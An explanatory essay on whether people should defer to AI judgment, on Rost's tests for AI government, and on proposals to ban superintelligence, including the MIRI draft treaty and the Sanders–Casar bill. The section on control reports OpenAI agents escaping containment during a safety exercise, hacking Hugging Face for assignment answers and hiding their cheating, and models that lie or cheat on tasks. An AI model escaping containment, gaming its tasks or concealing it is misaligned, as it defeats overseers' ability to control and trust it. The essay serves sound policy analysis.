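Most people are bad at recognizing when they have information that a machine lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random decisions would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact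 to dramatic events.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* covers only one US city, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, it suggests that Lange's condition describes a real situation that most judges can't recognise.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted a human to read their scans alongside a more accurate AI. Experiments suggest that such arrangements often reduce accuracy.

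In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

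| Share of answers correct | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People classifying birds came close to that limit, but people judging hotel reviews would have been right more often if they had always copied the AI.

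Pairs lost accuracy on decisions among set options (−0.27). They seemed to gain on open-ended tasks such as writing text or making images (0.19), but this estimate is based on only 34 results and the gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs gained 0.22 on average, but that is too few experiments to establish a benefit.

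Most of this research used AI that did not generate text or images, so the same three researchers later repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern hardly changed. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 171 results allow the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Without that test, an experiment can show that AI helps people do a task, but not whether their involvement improves on what the AI would do alone.

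Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, although they made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in controlled experiments, because other features of the experiments could explain them. The extracted data may also contain errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

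They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the systems must have been weaker than current models. Stronger AI would probably increase the loss on decisions, since a person would have fewer of its errors to catch and just as many chances to add their own.

Combining two advisers' judgments can produce less accurate decisions than following either adviser alone, even if both are *calibrated*. When a calibrated adviser gives a set of cases a 90% chance of being positive, exactly 90% of them are. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn two calibrated advisers' probabilities into a yes or no. They proved that if such a rule never does worse than the less accurate adviser, it must follow the same adviser essentially every time, except when the other is completely certain.

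The sensible rule of following whichever judge is more confident can produce worse decisions than following either judge alone. Suppose a doctor and a program answer the same 45 yes-or-no questions. Each answers "yes" to 40 of them with 90% confidence and gets 36 of those right. Each answers "no" to the other five with 80% confidence and gets four right. Both therefore score 40 out of 45, or 89%. They disagree on eight questions, and the correct answer to all eight is "no". A hospital that always follows the more confident of the two will choose "yes" on all eight and score only 36 out of 45, or 80%.

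A hospital can do better if it has records of past disagreements and uses them to learn which kinds of case the doctor judges better than the program. It could also let the doctor overrule the program only when she is certain it has made an obvious mistake, though this works only if her certainty is justified.

These results weaken one of Lange's arguments. He claims that someone has to watch for his four conditions, and that this is a reason to keep humans in control regardless of any moral or political values. The claim holds where people can recognise the conditions. Elsewhere, human control makes decisions less accurate, and its defenders have to justify it on other grounds, such as people's right to decide matters that affect them.

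### Does better judgment give a right to rule?

Raz's argument began as an account of political authority, in which an authority is legitimate if its orders help people act on reasons that already apply to them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI government. An AI would need to do more than govern better than people do, however, because people must still be able to judge its record for themselves.

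The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that expertise gives someone authority over others. A doctor may know that her patient would live longer if he stopped drinking, but she has no right to pour away his wine. Estlund's objection holds even if the expert knows best, so supporters of rule by AI need a further argument that an AI may give people orders.

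Immanuel Kant opposed guardians who impose their judgment on other people. His motto for the Enlightenment, quoted in the Issues in Science and Technology review of *The Age of AI*, was to have "the courage to use your own understanding". The motto is a weaker objection to deference than it sounds, because a patient who compares a program's record with her own and decides to follow the program has used her understanding. Kant's warning applies better to a public that can no longer make such a comparison, or whose rulers won't allow it.

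The philosopher John Danaher raised a related problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the reasons for them. Algorithms may improve the decisions while making participation and understanding harder. Danaher considered resisting such systems and adapting to them, and doubted that either approach would fully solve the problem.

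Rost examines the hardest case, a system far more capable than any human institution. He gives it much less power than a philosopher king. Its authority covers only a defined area, such as checking compliance with treaties, and people can suspend it and must periodically renew its mandate. He assumes it is trying to do its job. He applies six tests to it: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. He finds that it fails four of them because of the gap in ability itself.

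Rost thinks better design might fix two of the failures. The first is that a single system creates a single point of failure. Using several systems that check one another might avoid this. The second is that the system's scope will tend to grow, because a legislature that sees it outperform officials in one field has good reason to give it another. Courts or other independent reviewers might be able to keep it within its mandate.

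Rost thinks the failures on legitimacy and domination require new political theory. On a common liberal view, legitimate rulers must give reasons that citizens can follow. He distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that nobody could follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limits. The developer kept the program's workings secret, but COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood. Disclosure would not help if no human could follow the reasoning.

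The idea of domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. An AI ruler that people could not in practice stop would dominate them in Pettit's sense, even if it always treated them well.

Rost's most original claim is that the safeguards would all fail together if nobody could evaluate an AI's work. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governors, see whether inflation is on target and replace the leadership. All these checks require overseers who can evaluate the bank's work.

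A critic could object that Rost chose tests that only human rulers could pass. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is a fair reply, but he also treats failing any one of the six tests as enough to reject a proposal, while admitting that existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all. Applied strictly, that standard might also rule out central banks.

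### When human rule has victims

The best reply to these objections is that worse government harms people. Suppose an AI-run health service would save 10,000 people a year who die under a human-run one. Those people did not agree to die so that others could govern themselves, so anyone who insists on human rule must explain why their deaths are justified.

Rost accepts that this is the strongest case for AI government, but answers that people need an independent way to tell whether outcomes are better. A far more capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures capture what people value. This answer is convincing for a vague goal such as national wellbeing, but less so for deaths, which citizens can count without understanding the policy that reduced them. Citizens could also keep human management in some regions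 and compare the results.

A better answer is that the victims give officials a reason to follow the AI's advice, but not to give up the power to refuse it. An elected health minister who adopts the AI's plan saves the same 10,000 people. Keeping the power to refuse leads to more deaths only when the minister rejects good advice, though the bail study suggests that this could happen often.

But the power to refuse also protects people if the system fails or turns out to have other goals, so a supporter of AI rule who cares only about outcomes has to count that protection. Suppose wrong refusals caused 500 deaths a year. The power to refuse would still save lives on average if it removed a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a disaster that killed more than 500,000 people.

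That sacrifice is easiest to justify when mistakes would be hard to notice or reverse. It is much harder to justify for routine decisions with clear results, such as which ambulance to send. A legislature could reasonably let an AI make those decisions without case-by-case approval, and withdraw its authority if response times got worse. This also avoids Estlund's fallacy, because the AI's authority would come from the legislature and not from the AI's skill.

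Some disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates of lives and risks. If an AI reliably produced better results than self-government, with all the risks counted, people who value self-government only for its results should give it up. Those who value it for its own sake can still refuse, but they should admit that others may die as a result.

### Moral questions have no agreed score

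The accuracy of the AI in the worked example is known because people could check its answers. Nobody can compile a similar record for moral questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong or how much people owe future generations, because people disagree about the right answers. The track-record argument therefore gives little support for deferring to an AI on such questions.

Grundmann's argument is also weaker on moral questions. He requires that the evidence allow only one rational answer, but thoughtful people who agree on all the facts often reach different moral conclusions. One of his examples, taken from Lackey, is a trusted pastor who says that women are morally inferior to men. A parishioner who set aside her own moral reasons would lose her best grounds for doubting him.

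Many hard decisions combine a factual question with a moral one. A family deciding whether to continue life support may ask a program how likely the patient is to recover. If the program's past forecasts have been accurate, they should probably believe this one. But that accuracy is no reason to defer to it on whether a 2% chance of recovery justifies months of pain. They would do better to ask for the forecast alone than for a recommendation that combines it with a moral judgment.

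Researchers might be able to create a partial score. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so researchers could train a model only on writing from a slave-owning society and see whether it condemned slavery. Passing would be impressive, but such tests work only for questions that people have largely settled, and a good result might not carry over to questions that still divide them.

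Sometimes a person has reason to defer to a machine on a moral question even when nobody has scored its judgment. A mother dividing an inheritance may know that she favours her youngest child. A chatbot has no favourite among her children, so she could sensibly let it propose a division. But the chatbot's training gives it values of its own, and if millions of people defer to the same model, they will all share any moral error it makes.

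Deference can also leave people without an understanding of the reasons for an answer, which matters more in ethics than in medicine. A patient loses little by taking the right pill without knowing how it works, but someone who apologises only because a chatbot told her to has not understood what she did wrong and may have to ask again next time.

Jäger describes a "Socratic" authority, which may not know the answer but helps people understand the subject. It gives them new reasons to consider and shows them how their existing reasons fit together. An AI could do this by pointing out a consequence someone had overlooked or an inconsistency in her views, and she could then judge the argument for herself. A persuasive model might still lead her to a bad conclusion, so she should also ask it for the best argument on the other side.

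## Who wants to prohibit superhuman AI, and what would be forbidden?

Rost assumed that people could suspend his AI government and that it was trying to do its job. People who want to prohibit superintelligence doubt both assumptions. In March 2023 they asked companies for a voluntary six-month pause. By September 2026 two members of the US Congress were proposing a permanent ban, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

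These proposals would exempt systems that are superhuman only at narrow tasks, such as chess engines, and prohibit AI that is good at nearly everything. They differ over how a court or an inspector would recognise such AI.

### From the pause letter to the Statement

More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the pause letter of March 2023, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if laboratories would not stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They objected to leaving decisions about the future of civilisation to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase quoted in *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the same data-centre bill.

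Some of those tech leaders say they would slow down if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February. These promises are easy to make, because neither man has to do anything until all his rivals agree. But they also suggest that the companies might resist a binding rule less than their behaviour implies.

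In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by four of their colleagues (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), summarises the book's thesis that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a disaster, whereas the 2023 signers had worried that nobody could rule one out. They want a worldwide halt with no fixed end date, because they think researchers would need to understand AI far better than they do now before resuming.

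The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement would therefore let companies keep building more powerful models, as long as those models stayed below that level.

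The signers, who have little else in common, include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the Pope's AI adviser, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The White House was unmoved, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI.

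Russell, who signed both documents, described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Drug regulation supports his description, since companies can't sell a new medicine until they have shown that it is safe, and this isn't usually called a ban. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run and which agency will judge them. The Statement doesn't say how a developer could show that both its conditions had been met, or who would decide.

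### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is much more specific. It measures the size of a *training run*, the process that produces a model, by the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, or FLOP. It sets two thresholds:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.

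Smaller training runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including ones whose training exceeded the upper threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the treaty, its owners could keep running it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

Scher and colleagues argue that the thresholds are enforceable because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Governments would find the existing chips, track new ones and move large collections into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

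That chip limit enforces the upper threshold much better than the lower one. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second during training, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations but only about a week to reach 10^22. Someone with half a million dollars could therefore train a small model without the required approval, and inspectors would have to detect it some other way.

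The number of training operations also becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect a model trained with 10^24 operations in a few years to be more capable than one trained with that many today, perhaps much more. The treaty would therefore restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to verify. This is its most intrusive part, because a government can count chips but would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what a mathematician is working on.

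The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on an executive council, which could admit other members. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages and think the halt might last decades. They admit that the halt would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They also admit the political will does not exist. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter but now runs the AI company xAI, and has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

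### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September. In between, they narrowed the definition of superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have them. According to their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, the system must exceed human performance "across most domains".

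A system that is about as good as a competent professional in law, medicine and accounting, but no better, could have fallen under the first definition but does not fall under the second. The sponsors may have decided to exclude *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the usual name for AI that equals people at all kinds of tasks, or they may only have been making their wording consistent. Even on 3 September, they used "surpass" human intelligence in their press release and "match or exceed" in their summary.

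The bill's second definition, for AI that could disempower humanity, also changed. On 3 September it mentioned "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. By 23 September the sponsors' description had dropped "undermining", a vague word that might have covered a program for writing propaganda.

The narrower definition of superintelligence doesn't make the bill narrow, however, because it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile reading of the text, explains that the bill lists six such traits and that a single one is enough. They include the capacity to:

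- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it;
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside the company that made it.

A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this means systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's upper threshold. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the 10^25 threshold. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development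 and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The Statement's signers would wait for evidence that superintelligence is safe, but the bill's pause on advanced AI ends once officials complete their paperwork, whether or not anyone has learned to control the systems. The pause could also last much longer than the sponsors intend. A president who disliked the department might leave its posts empty, which would keep the pause in force even though he would presumably dislike it more than the department.

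Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action to dissolve a company, cancel its charter and end its business permanently. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who went ahead with a training run despite suspecting it would produce a banned trait might therefore be at risk.

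The sponsors argue that voluntary promises have failed. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or delay development if their systems advanced faster than their safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In the summer of 2026 all three acknowledged that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems, but none of them stopped development.

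Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill's text appeared, Trump told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered federal documents to call all AI "super intelligence", which may make the bill harder to explain.

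Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Both versions of the bill were still in committee then, Landes noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and a bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans would support it. British lawmakers want a similar ban on superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

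### Would the proposals cover the AI of late 2026?

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Until when | Who could lift it | Leading models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they had imposed it | Covered |
| Statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Not covered |
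| Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Superintelligence can be built safely | The coalition, led by the US and China | Existing models allowed, successors banned |
| Bill's pause | Developing systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | The department has staff and rules | The department | Almost certainly covered |
| Bill's ban | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Permanent | Congress | Probably covered |

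The letter's threshold, GPT-4, is now the most outdated. Many ordinary models outperform it, so a pause on the same terms would stop much of the industry.

AI does not yet meet the Statement's definition, which requires it to beat all humans at most cognitive tasks. Models have proved famous theorems, but OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours. Yudkowsky and Soares also write about AI that does not exist yet, but they would stop the work that leads to it.

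The bill's main definition is harder to apply, because "human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist. A leading model probably knows more law, chemistry and history than an average adult, and writes better code. A court that used the average adult as its standard might therefore find that superintelligence already exists, while one that used the best specialist would reach the same answer as under the Statement. The definition from 3 September was even easier to satisfy. On the day the sponsors announced it, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said the model could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

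There is much less doubt under the list of precursor traits. Reason notes that the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. Independently, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The list also includes the capacity to deceive humans. Nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, so a strict court could apply that trait to models far weaker than the leading ones.

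The sponsors could reply that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could remove the trait from a model rather than destroy it. This may be possible for some traits, but the ability to speed up AI research is largely programming skill, so removing it would probably make the model unfit for much of its ordinary work. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, but he would need a narrower list to make sure of that.

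### The argument for prohibition

The campaigners differ on details, but most of them rely on three premises:

1. Nobody can be confident of controlling a superintelligence.
2. If control failed, people might never get it back.
3. The public would bear this risk and has not agreed to it.

They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence until people can control it and the public consents.

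**Control is not assured.** Engineers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. Nobody can read the model's goals from its weights or give it better goals by changing a few of them. Scher and colleagues add that companies have yet to solve far easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing what their makers forbid, and models sometimes lie or cheat on the tasks they are given.

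In July 2026, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. Axios reports that they also tried to hide their cheating. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

The main objection is that these incidents came from flaws in how the tests were set up, which companies can fix. Meta's model got onto the internet because someone had misconfigured a test. The OpenAI agents acted to get answers to an assignment, not to gain power over anyone. Engineers also usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and improving it, which a ban would prevent.

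All of that is true, but the premise requires only that control is not assured, and a company that needs two weeks to notice a breakout can hardly assure it. The point about learning from failure is more serious. Scher and colleagues answer that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Nobody knows whether that is right. Continued development is the best way to solve the problems of stronger systems if they resemble those of weaker ones, but otherwise it may leave developers facing them unprepared.

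**Failure may be irreversible.** People who build a bad bridge can build another one, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might prevent anyone from correcting it, or might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

One objection is that the 10% is a guess. Reactor designers can estimate the risk of an accident from the failure records of pumps and valves, but there are no such records for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave less. Still, the lack of records is no reason to assume that the risk is small.

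A better objection is that delay is also irreversible for those who die waiting. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million annual deaths worldwide, but building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people, and waiting would remove that risk entirely. Building now would cause 820 million deaths on average, while each year of waiting would leave 30 million deaths unprevented. After about 27 years, the delay would have led to more deaths than it avoided. If waiting only halved the risk, that point would come after about 14 years. If waiting removed the risk entirely but the risk was only 1% to begin with, it would come in less than three.

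By this calculation, a short moratorium is easy to defend, but the decades-long one that Scher and colleagues envisage may not be. Their best reply is that the calculation includes only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a far longer wait. Much of the disagreement about how long a ban should last depends on whether to count people who don't yet exist.

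Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody building superhuman AI has asked humanity whether it agrees. People who dislike motorcycles can refuse to ride one, but they can't opt out of human extinction. His colleague Max Tegmark overstates their poll's result when he says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure includes everyone who did not favour unregulated development.

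Critics can reply that new technologies rarely get public consent in advance, and that Americans elected a president who wants superintelligence. A ban would also impose risks without consent, for instance on patients who might die before a cure arrives. Most voters preferred guardrails to a ban when pollsters offered both.

These replies don't refute Aguirre's complaint, but the complaint isn't enough to justify a ban. It shows that a legislature should decide, rather than a handful of companies. If Congress debated the risk openly and voted to allow superintelligence, Americans would have consented in the way they consent to most laws, and only people outside the United States could still make the complaint.

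The three premises also don't support a permanent prohibition. If the problem is that people can't control superintelligence and haven't agreed to it, the ban should end when they can and do. The Statement would lift the ban on those conditions, while the bill would keep it until Congress passed another law. Congress can repeal any statute, which narrows the difference, but under the bill people who wanted to end the ban would have to win a vote, while under the Statement's terms people who wanted to keep it would have to win one once the conditions were met.

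Many campaigners add that superintelligence is unnecessary because narrower tools can deliver the benefits. Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a model built only for that purpose, is a good example. But the systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 were general. If it turns out that AI needs general ability to be useful in science, a ban will prevent more of the benefits than the campaigners expect.

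### Mandatory standards and licences

The main alternative to prohibition is requiring developers to pass safety tests or obtain a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a lighter draft bill, which relies on developers' own safety frameworks and independent organisations to verify them. Both bills would go further than the order Trump signed in June 2026, which set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence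 Act*.

Some people who take superintelligence seriously support standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Others, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause in one country unless there is an international agreement.

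There are good reasons to prefer standards to a ban. Under standards, a regulator can approve a harmless model and refuse a dangerous one, whereas a ban based on computing power or a list of traits treats them alike. A regulator can also change a bad test without waiting for Congress. Standards are also more likely to become law, which matters if the realistic alternative is no regulation.

Reason magazine objects that the Sanders–Casar bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The same objection applies to licensing, because a licensing agency also acts before any harm occurs. Someone who accepts the objection should prefer to let victims sue afterwards, but lawsuits are a poor remedy for a catastrophe.

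Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". An agency can't test for what nobody knows how to measure. If it demanded proof of safety, it would have to refuse every application, so licensing would amount to a moratorium, while a weaker requirement would mean approving systems whose risks it did not understand. Obernolte's draft includes a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so somebody would have to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

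This reply is a strong objection to licensing superintelligence but a weak one to licensing existing systems, because evaluators can already test whether a model will help someone make a virus or break into a server. Sanders and Casar seem to agree, since their bill would require charters and approvals for advanced AI after the pause ended. The two camps disagree mainly about whether there should also be some AI that no licence can permit.

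The timing of the test also matters. Hawley's bill would forbid deployment without compliance, but the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release. A licence needed only to sell a model would have come too late. People who prefer standards because of such incidents therefore have reason to want them applied during development, as the plans and approvals in the Sanders–Casar bill would be.

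### Bans on use that already exist

While Congress debates systems that nobody has built yet, some authorities have banned particular uses of existing AI. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

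Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Under its law, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but they can't let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with a client. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

The reasoning behind both kinds of ban holds even if AI stays under control. A school sets an essay so that the pupil learns to write one, and a chatbot that writes it for her defeats the purpose, however good the essay is. Engines are banned during chess games for the same reason. This reasoning grows stronger as AI improves, because a better chatbot tempts pupils more to let it do the work.

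The case against AI therapists rests partly on the opposite concern, that they aren't good enough. A chatbot may miss signs that someone is suicidal, and it has no licence that could be revoked. If trials showed that it helped patients more than human therapists do, that part of the case would no longer hold. Illinois would then have to decide whether it still wants a human therapist for other reasons, such as having somebody to hold responsible.

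Bans on use can also fail without disastrous results. A pupil in Los Angeles can open a chatbot at home, but a school ban may still do some good during school hours. If it does harm, the district can drop it next term and compare its results with those of schools that never had one. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can't run that comparison, because they say a single developer who ignored the ban could kill everyone.

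## Would prohibition make countries more or less secure?

A national ban leaves foreign developers free to continue. If the United States banned superintelligence and China did not, China might gain the lead in defence, cyber operations and intelligence. Supporters of prohibition answer that the lead is worthless if nobody can control the system that provides it. Who is right depends mainly on how likely a loss of control is and whether each government can see what the other is building.

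### The case for staying ahead

President Trump is the most powerful person to object to prohibition on these grounds. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that whoever wins in AI "wins" (RedState's *Trump*, 2026), and he promised to encourage the technology while the Justice Department watched it. Since he calls all AI "super intelligence", that promise covered the whole industry. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he also dismissed warnings that AI will kill everyone, attributing them to the people who had warned about global warming.

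Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China on AI, said in November that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models to break into computers, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is a good reason not to let Chinese models overtake American ones, but it counts less against a halt in both countries, because the attackers' models would stop improving too.

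Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks democracies can slow down, though only by as much as their lead over China, according to a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

The American lead over China in AI is fairly short. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at about seven months based on public release dates, plus perhaps two more because American companies hold back their best models for longer.

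But Chinese laboratories would find it harder to overtake American ones than to catch up with them. They train on the output of American models, buy the same training data later at a lower price, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. The leading American laboratories also have about 16 times as much computing power. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States would probably lose some but not all of its lead. This is a good argument for letting one country slow down, but it doesn't justify an indefinite ban in one country, because competitors would eventually overtake that country even if they advanced slowly.

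Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. People in Washington told Qian they would be comfortable slowing down once the United States was further ahead, but nobody could say how far ahead it needed to be. They also worry about Chinese strengths that matter little for building advanced models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. Anyone who opposes a pause because of China should therefore say how large a lead would be enough, because otherwise no evidence could change their position.

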